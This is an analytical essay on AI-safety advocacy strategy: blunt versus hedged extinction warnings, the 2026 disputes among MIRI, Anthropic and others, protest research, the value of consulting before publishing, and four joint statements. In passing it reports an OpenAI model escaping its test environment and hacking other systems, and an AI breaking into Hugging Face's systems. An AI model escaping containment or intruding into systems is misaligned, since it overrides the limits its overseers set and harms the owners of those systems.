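It isn't clear which of these findings apply to a prediction that everyone will die. If people treat it like the radical demands in Simpson's experiments, Yudkowsky and MIRI lose support by calling for a shutdown, and everyone else is mostly unaffected. But an earlier version of the research on the activist's dilemma, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, lists inflammatory rhetoric among extreme tactics, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. If listeners hear a prediction of doom as inflammatory rhetoric, the whole cause may lose support, though moderates might gain a little by comparison.

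The climate comparison also has a weakness that matters more than the choice of tactics. In Berglund's survey, 82% of British respondents already agreed that climate change was important, so Friends of the Earth did not need Just Stop Oil to convince people of that. Cautious people who warn about AI need listeners to accept at least part of what the blunt ones claim. It is harder to argue for safety audits on the grounds that AI might escape human control if the audience has just laughed at that idea, and easier if the audience has just been persuaded of it.

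Individual stories support both answers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how John Sherman, a Baltimore video producer who knew nothing about AI, became a full-time campaigner after coming across Yudkowsky's *TIME* article. The blogger Scott Alexander often hears from readers who dismissed the risk after encountering MIRI and took it seriously only after reading something gentler.

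Sherman himself later became a possible source of contamination. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement but parted with him a little over two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want AI shut down. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates who distance themselves from radicals to benefit more from the contrast, but nobody measured whether the center benefited.

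No experiment seems to have tested how AI protests affect moderate groups. *Go Mobilize*, which drew lessons for AI from European protests against genetically modified food, noted in 2023 that nobody had done significant research on whether AI protests work. Trials since then have mostly compared messages.

### Is it misleading to ask for less?

Some blunt advocates think this question overlooks a problem with how cautious advocates speak. Nate Soares of MIRI complained in 2025 that people who fear superintelligence often talk to officials about something more respectable, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He said they sound embarrassed when they do mention extinction, and he thinks this makes listeners take the danger less seriously. He especially dislikes the argument that a danger deserves attention even if its probability is tiny, because it leads people to think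 the probability is tiny, which most of those who make the argument don't believe.

Soares wants people to find a position they can state without embarrassment, rather than adopt his own forecast. For many, that position might be that the race to superintelligence is reckless and should stop. He thinks they dwell on whether the risk is 25% or 90%, so they sound unsure about a race they would oppose at either number.

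How much a mild warning misleads depends on what the listener expects. Suppose she thinks an expert is equally likely to be very worried or only slightly worried, and that slightly worried experts give mild warnings 90% of the time. If she believes very worried experts give mild warnings only 20% of the time, hearing one should cut her estimate that this expert is very worried from 50% to 18%. If she believes they do so 80% of the time, her estimate should fall only to 47%. So an official who is used to lobbyists may realize that a mild warning can hide serious worry, while an ordinary viewer assumes the expert is only slightly worried. But once everyone knows that experts hedge, people learn almost nothing from a mild warning, even when the expert means it.

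Connor Leahy and Gabe go further than Soares and call this kind of tact lying. In 2023 Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe had been asking politicians and investors to support a moratorium. They kept meeting people who privately wanted AI development to stop but promoted something milder because they thought stopping was impossible. Their main example of a milder proposal was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Politicians who saw safety researchers endorse these policies reasonably concluded that the researchers thought it was safe to continue, and told Leahy that he was in a small minority.

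One critic argued by analogy that a campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly ask for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as they don't hide that they would prefer $20. That seems right, and it narrows the accusation to people who conceal their preference. Another critic asked whether most people at the organisations Leahy criticised really wanted to stop. If they didn't, he was mistaking disagreement for dishonesty.

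Concealment does happen, though. A commenter on the same post recalled a Senate hearing in May 2023 at which Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's old remark about superhuman AI threatening humanity's existence, then asked about jobs, and Altman talked about jobs too. When Gary Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", so a senator could have left the hearing without learning that he had ever meant extinction.

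Soares's own test case is SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its supporters to say plainly that it was about extinction. A critic replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and that the companies lobbying against it would have opposed it about as strongly. Soares remembers thinking at the time that his version was less likely to pass but would do more for public debate, though he admits this could be hindsight. Advocates will judge that trade-off differently depending on whether they want a law this year or a change in the debate.

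### The quarrel of 2026

The dispute became personal in 2026, when Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, criticised effective altruists on X. He accused Dario Amodei and some people around Open Philanthropy of spreading the idea that anyone worried about AI should play down their concern to avoid looking alarmist and save their influence for later. He thought society depends on experts who simply say what they think.

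Alexander replied that this was false. Amodei had publicly given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", and he didn't think the situation was hopeless, so he didn't say it was. Alexander added that Amodei sometimes wrote strangely because he was trying to reach people whom MIRI had driven away. Alexander said he felt like "a chump trying to cooperate" while MIRI and PauseAI attacked everybody else's strategy.

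Bensinger replied that giving a number on stage when asked is a poor substitute for a warning. He proposed judging a company by its average statement, with each statement weighted by how hard the company tries to get people to see it. By that standard, he found a large "candor gap" at Anthropic. Its front page had no urgent warning, and its chief executive, Amodei, had told lawmakers about the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" while expecting powerful AI within a few years. That September, Amodei said the industry had lied about the risks "for too long", which makes Bensinger's complaint harder to dismiss.

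Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought Bensinger and Alexander were both wrong about what other people believed. Nobody at Open Philanthropy had ever pressed him to play down his concerns. He thought Amodei was sincerely less worried about an AI takeover than Bensinger assumed, though he found Amodei's position indefensible. He also thought Alexander blamed MIRI too much, since most of the people Amodei wants to convince have never heard of it and find catastrophe implausible anyway.

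Bensinger then apologised for sloppy wording and for seeming to accuse all of Open Philanthropy's staff. Alexander took back his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining others, which he had inferred from the posts of several people who worked there. He had judged MIRI by a few of its most visible staff, even though he had been through many such arguments. An official who has met none of them is unlikely to do better.

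### Experts, activists and what they do to each other

Experts can follow some advice to be careful and still be blunt. In 2026 a former physicist who works on messaging for ControlAI, a group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, urged AI experts to stop giving opinions on subjects other than AI. He argued that audiences listen to experts for their knowledge, so a remark about party politics persuades nobody and puts off half the audience. He added that opponents will search hours of podcasts for such a remark and use it against every other expert. His example was Geoffrey Hinton, who brought up the invasion of the Capitol in a public conversation with Bernie Sanders. After an awkward silence, Sanders said "Okay" and changed the subject.

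This fits the evidence that *Nature* lost the trust of Trump supporters by endorsing Joe Biden. Some readers objected that climate scientists and doctors had tried for years to sound neutral and lost the public to influencers anyway. But an expert can say forcefully that AI may kill everyone and still decline to discuss elections, so Soares could accept nearly all of this advice.

Richard Ngo's objection is more fundamental because it concerns how campaigning affects the campaigners. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote about this in 2023, feared that AI safety would come to resemble the parts of the environmental movement that oppose nuclear power. People committed to the view that a problem is desperate may come to resent anything that makes it look solvable. He had already seen someone object to useful safety research because it helped AI companies look responsible. He also noticed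 people hesitating to pay for ChatGPT, though their hesitation costs OpenAI almost nothing and mainly signals which side they are on.

Critics argued the opposite. Researchers might enjoy their work, make steady progress and still be too late, while a movement like environmentalism could win laws and enormous sums for research, as it did for clean energy. Ngo did not deny that advocacy could be valuable, and he has also criticised the quiet approach. Transformer reports that, in a survey of 17 AI safety experts, he said the field had put too much into fundraising and back-room deals, which are hard for outsiders to tell apart from seeking power. Advocacy and the quiet approach can both damage a community's thinking, and it isn't clear which does so faster.

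### Starting from jobs

Many campaigners would rather start with what people already fear than choose between hedging and predicting doom. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will draw hundreds of people, but protests about extinction won't. He thinks these issues all stem from a few unaccountable executives having too much power. Sherman, whose main concern is extinction, agrees and calls the other issues "side roads" to the same destination.

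The case has some experimental support. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults each read about one harm from AI and then said how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100. It also reports that about 300 people attended PauseAI's largest protest, in London that February. Willingness to act is a better measure for a movement than worry, but people who say they would act often don't. The trial also took place six months before Coxon's resignation.

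That summer the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules worked with men and women on both sides. It started with present problems such as jobs and data centres, then described the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and only then turned to future catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and we can't tell from these how much of the effect came from the order.

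Anton Leicht objects that a coalition formed around jobs and data centres may get a law about those issues and drop extinction when it has to compromise. He also worries that a badly run popular movement would waste the field's credibility with experts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, told Transformer that such an alliance would fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the subject, and gave arguments about data centres' water use as an example. McCoy answers that Congress will write laws about AI anyway, and will listen to whoever turns up.

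Everyday harms from AI do not automatically produce a movement either. Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes how facial recognition software misidentified Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit, and how his arrest helped activists win bans on the technology in some cities. But such campaigns have stayed local and separate, and people who win a ban on facial recognition may have no reason to start campaigning about superintelligence.

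Leahy's charge of dishonesty applies to only some versions of this strategy. A campaigner who fears extinction but speaks only about jobs gives people a false idea of what the campaign is for. The Engagious story doesn't mislead people in this way, because it eventually gets to catastrophe. Soares would presumably still object to how long it takes to get there, especially with an official who has only ten minutes.

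### Which of these disagreements could evidence settle?

It would be fairly cheap to test how blunt warnings affect cautious ones. Researchers could randomly split people into three equal groups and give one a prediction of extinction to read, another a demand for a shutdown and the third something unrelated. Everyone would then judge the same modest proposal for AI audits. Each group would need about 800 people to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as those Simpson and colleagues found. To check whether the proposal stops benefiting from the contrast with blunt warnings and starts to suffer by association, researchers could wait two weeks before showing it to some people, or have a commentator tell them that it came from the same camp as the warnings.

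Soares's claim about hedging is testable too. After a real briefing, researchers could ask legislative staff how likely they think the speaker considers extinction, and compare their answers with the speaker's own estimate. An anonymous survey of safety researchers could show whether most of them want AI development to stop, as Leahy suspected, or already say what they think in public.

Ngo's worry would take years to check because it is about how a community's habits change. Even if Bensinger and Alexander agreed on exactly what Amodei believes and how audiences react to him, they could still disagree about how loudly someone building a dangerous technology should warn people about it.

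## Would asking others first have helped?

Advocates who disagree about how loudly to warn people could still read one another's drafts. Prior consultation means showing a planned statement to others who share the concern before publishing it, without necessarily letting any of them block it. A reader may find a mistake, suggest a clearer phrase or advise waiting a week. She can also prepare her own answer for journalists. But she usually can't stop a determined author. Several people advised MIRI in 2024 to be more diplomatic, and it considered and rejected their advice. Nobody at the Future of Life Institute could plausibly have talked Yudkowsky out of his *TIME* article when he thought everyone's life was at stake.

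Readers of a draft are most useful for catching errors, because only one of them has to notice. If five people read independently and each has a 30% chance of spotting a bad citation, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them will. Provided the author listens, one observant reader is enough to prevent the kind of harm that one mistaken person can cause in the unilateralist's curse.

### Three drafts

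The Future of Life Institute consulted widely on the pause letter. The draft contained a false claim about GPT-5 that the published letter did not, which suggests that somebody noticed the error.

The institute consulted people who broadly agreed with it, but apparently not the researchers whose evidence it used. The letter cited twelve works, and one of them was *Stochastic Parrots*. Any of that paper's authors would have objected at once to the phrase "human-competitive intelligence", and the institute could have found this out by emailing the researchers it cited. A sceptical reader might also have asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute had a reasonable answer, but published it two days after the letter made the news.

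Fixing these flaws would have spared the institute the headlines about experts disowning the letter. Gebru and her colleagues would still have disliked it, because they objected to its emphasis as well as the citation. Musk's signature would still have attracted suspicion. Brussels called the letter alarmist and the senators feared falling behind America's rivals because of the pause itself. An adviser could have removed those problems only by persuading the institute to drop its main request, which would also have lost the letter most of its attention.

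The wording in Yudkowsky's article that led people to think he was proposing nuclear strikes would have been even easier to fix. His clarifications over the next two days show that he could already explain what he meant, so he only needed someone to ask him before he published. He could have shown the draft to a few friends outside the field, as one reader later did with the published article.

A clearer article would still have proposed bombing data centres in countries that had not signed any agreement, and that proposal appalled many of the people who understood it correctly. It would also have made no difference at the White House, where the laughter followed the prediction that everyone would die. Yudkowsky would never have agreed to cut that prediction. If the institute had known about the article, it might have asked him to wait a fortnight, so that reporters were less likely to report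 it together with the letter. But he was responding to the letter, and *TIME* presumably wanted his response while the letter was news.

Coxon's thread gave readers nothing to do, and someone who followed Congress could have suggested a sentence to fix that. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, two members of the House had already introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend work on AI models that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Naming the bill would have given officials something to support, though Coxon might also have lost some people who shared his fear but disliked the bill.

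Coxon might also have said more plainly which company he was accusing of what. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares, 2026) describes a television interview that September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill everyone. Amodei replied that Coxon had not mainly been criticising Anthropic, and Coxon rejected this almost immediately. A clearer thread would have made Amodei's claim harder to defend, but an executive under pressure might have made it anyway.

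No reader of Coxon's draft could have changed what his colleagues wrote in reply. Newport quotes Hubinger's reply, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" The "we" made it easier for Newport to treat the warning as Anthropic's own. A colleague who saw the reply first could have changed "we" to "many of us" in a few seconds, but people seldom share drafts of their replies on X.

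Advice might also have made Coxon's thread less effective. An adviser would have had no reason to expect 169 million views, and a cautious one might well have asked him to soften the sentence about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade. Critics would then have had less to mock, but the plain wording may be part of why people outside the industry paid attention.

### Five friends or one outsider

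Readers' advice on whether to publish at all is harder to use, because the author has to weigh their opinions against one another. In the earlier example, one judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 wrongly approves a harmful warning worth −1 16% of the time. The author could instead ask four other people, average all five estimates and publish only if the average is above zero. If the five errors are independent, the average's error has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the group wrongly approves the warning about 1% of the time.

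Advocates' errors are probably not independent, though. If the errors of n judges have a correlation of r, the variance of their average is:

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With five judges and a correlation of 0.8, the variance is (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5, or 0.84. The standard deviation is then about 0.92, and the group wrongly approves the warning about 14% of the time, only two percentage points less often than one person deciding alone.

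| Whose estimates the author averages | Chance of approving a warning worth −1 |
|---|---|
| The author's alone | 16% |
| Five people with independent errors | 1% |
| Five people whose errors correlate at 0.8 | 14% |
| A thousand people whose errors correlate at 0.8 | 13% |
| The author and one person with independent errors | 8% |

So asking one independent outsider helps more than asking a thousand friends who think like the author. How much she helps also depends on how much weight the author gives her opinion. If she joins the five like-minded people and her opinion counts as much as each of theirs, the chance of a mistake falls from 14% to 10%. If it counts as much as all of theirs together, the chance falls to 7%.

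Nobody has measured how closely advocates' errors are correlated, and 0.8 may be too high. But all three authors seem to have consulted mostly people who already shared their fears, if they consulted anyone. The pause letter had the most readers, yet it contained a mistake that researchers outside that circle noticed immediately. A useful outsider for these drafts, perhaps a legislator's assistant or a sceptical machine-learning researcher, would have shared the aim of preventing disaster but known a different audience.

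Averaging also makes rejecting a good warning less likely. Five independent judges who averaged their estimates would wrongly reject a warning worth +1 about 1% of the time, compared with 58% if each had a veto.

### Four statements that people signed together

Since 2023, organisers have published at least four short statements written so that people who disagree about AI could sign them.

| Statement | Signatories | What they asked for | What they left out |
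|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | More than 350 at publication | That the world make extinction risk from AI a priority | Any particular action |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | More than 134,000 | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Who would enforce the ban |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day | American support for tools that could slow AI development | Extinction, and any slowdown now |
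| The MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | More than 1,000 within a week | That people reject Anthropic's attempt to "amass power" | Extinction, and any policy |

The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 is 22 words long. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept it short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. On the page for its *Statement on AI Risk*, the center explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe dangers. It hoped to create "common knowledge", so that experts would know that others were worried and that everyone else knew it too. David Krueger, who helped push for the statement, said people used to mock him for his concerns, according to Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction experts warn*.

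Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. The center's press release, *Top AI Scientists Warn*, also lists philosophers, economists, and experts on pandemics, nuclear weapons and the climate. They could all sign without agreeing on how likely extinction was, when it might happen or what to do. Sam Altman signed even though he had criticised the pause letter.

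The signatories had asked for nothing specific, so nobody could call their request unworkable, and Ursula von der Leyen could quote them without committing herself to a pause. The share of Britons who named AI as a likely cause of extinction had also risen by then, though ChatGPT may have caused the rise. Newspapers concentrated on the technology executives who had signed, and some suspected them of seeking publicity or favourable regulation. Redrafting could not have prevented this, because the suspicion was about who had signed.

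In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for much more, a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its two conditions for lifting the ban let people sign whether they expected scientists to agree on safety within five years or never. The signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon, but the heads of the leading laboratories, who had signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one. Nearly all of the 134,000 signatories first saw the text in its finished form, so their signatures don't show that the institute consulted widely. Politicians have since introduced bills to ban superintelligence, though nothing connects those bills to the statement in particular.

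The laboratory employees who signed Pacing the Frontier needed wording they could defend to their employers. They wrote that AI might soon develop faster than people could understand or control, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the organisers were clever to ask only for preparation and to write "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "stop".

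These choices brought in people who wanted very different things. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, one OpenAI employee opposed stopping AI, while another thought the world might urgently need an indefinite ban. Both companies endorsed the letter. Another commentator used LinkedIn staff numbers to estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed it.

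Soares called the letter progress but went through it clause by clause to show what was lost in reaching agreement. He objected most to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", since AI also has the potential to wipe people out. He suspected that "emerging risks" was meant to make readers think of recent hacking incidents, while many signatories had in mind machines that replace humanity. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that sentence too, but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. He agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it. An official who thought the letter was about hacking would have misunderstood what many signatories feared, and Leahy and Soares complain about this kind of misunderstanding.

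The careful wording had mixed success. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly reported that the workers wanted tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary", but *Fortune*'s headline called this a "slowdown plan". Mowshowitz complains that many opponents also ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and doing so. But the vocabulary lasted. Amodei titled his essay that September, which appealed for a slower pace, "We Must Pace the Frontier". One of Mowshowitz's readers, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that such letters give policymakers cover to act. Another reader doubted that this American government would share control of such an important technology with anyone.

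*The MisAnthropic Statement* brought together people who agreed more about Anthropic than about AI. It lists Soares and the leaders of PauseAI beside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. It also lists Steven Pinker, who has long doubted predictions of AI doom, and three winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Hendrycks as saying that they "disagree on almost everything". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin reports that one of the center's more specific charges was that Anthropic had dropped its promises to pause on its own if necessary.

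The list of prominent signatories includes nobody from Anthropic, although worried employees there are also part of the field and the statement affects how people see them. So a statement can have more than a thousand signatories and still be uncoordinated advocacy. Investors seem to have taken little notice. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale went ahead the next day and raised a record sum of more than $81 billion. The statement might still make it harder for the company to recruit people who care about safety, but that would take longer to show.

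Of the four texts, only the 2023 one uses the word "extinction" in the part that people signed, and it is also the only one that contains no specific request. Organisers who made a demand or an accusation left the word out of that part, presumably because people agree on a demand more easily than on the reasons for it. None of the four attracted attention on the scale of Coxon's thread. They seem to have caused less embarrassment than the pause letter or the *TIME* article, but this may be because their organisers chose milder or narrower claims, which a lone author could also have done.

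### What asking costs

Delay probably did little harm in these episodes. The pause letter made the news about two weeks after GPT-4 came out, despite all the consultation. The employees published their letter 12 days after Hugging Face announced that an AI had broken into its systems. They had probably started on it before the announcement, since the letter doesn't mention the break-in, but they evidently didn't need months.

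Leaks can do more damage, as the false names on the pause letter showed, and the danger is greater for an employee. If Coxon had passed a draft around Anthropic, his managers might have seen it before he resigned. Even a letter that Amodei signed made many people nervous. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, includes 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134, nearly a quarter. Coxon could more safely have asked one trusted person outside the company. If she didn't think like his colleagues, that would have given him most of the benefit, by the arithmetic above.

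Giving others a veto would have prevented some of these statements. Amodei signed Pacing the Frontier, which Soares criticised as too soft. Soares signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which attacked Amodei's company. If each man had needed the other's approval, neither text would exist in a similar form. The same is true of the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article. Asking only for comments would have avoided this problem, though an author who asks for comments and then ignores them may annoy people more than one who never asked.

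Consultation can also make a warning look like part of a campaign. After Coxon resigned, many people on X accused those who warn about AI of running a paid influence operation. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine were already in use but rose sharply after the thread. Johnston concludes that people connected to the AI industry and the White House drove much of this. But he picked accounts that were already promoting the accusations, so his count can't show how many other people believed them. He also later signed the MisAnthropic Statement.

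Coxon faced these accusations even though there is no evidence that anyone helped him write his thread, so consulting even fewer people might have helped him little. Lambert guesses in Interconnects that some prominent politicians may have known of Coxon's plan, but offers no proof. If Coxon had sent drafts to a dozen advocacy groups, critics looking for a campaign would have found real messages to quote.

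Authors can weaken the charge by saying who helped them, as the Future of Life Institute did two days after the pause letter made the news. The Center for AI Safety was less clear about its part in the MisAnthropic Statement. Its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says the center "joined a rare coalition", but its newsletter six days later says the center led the statement. The difference hardly matters to the argument about Anthropic, but a critic looking for a hidden campaign could easily use it.
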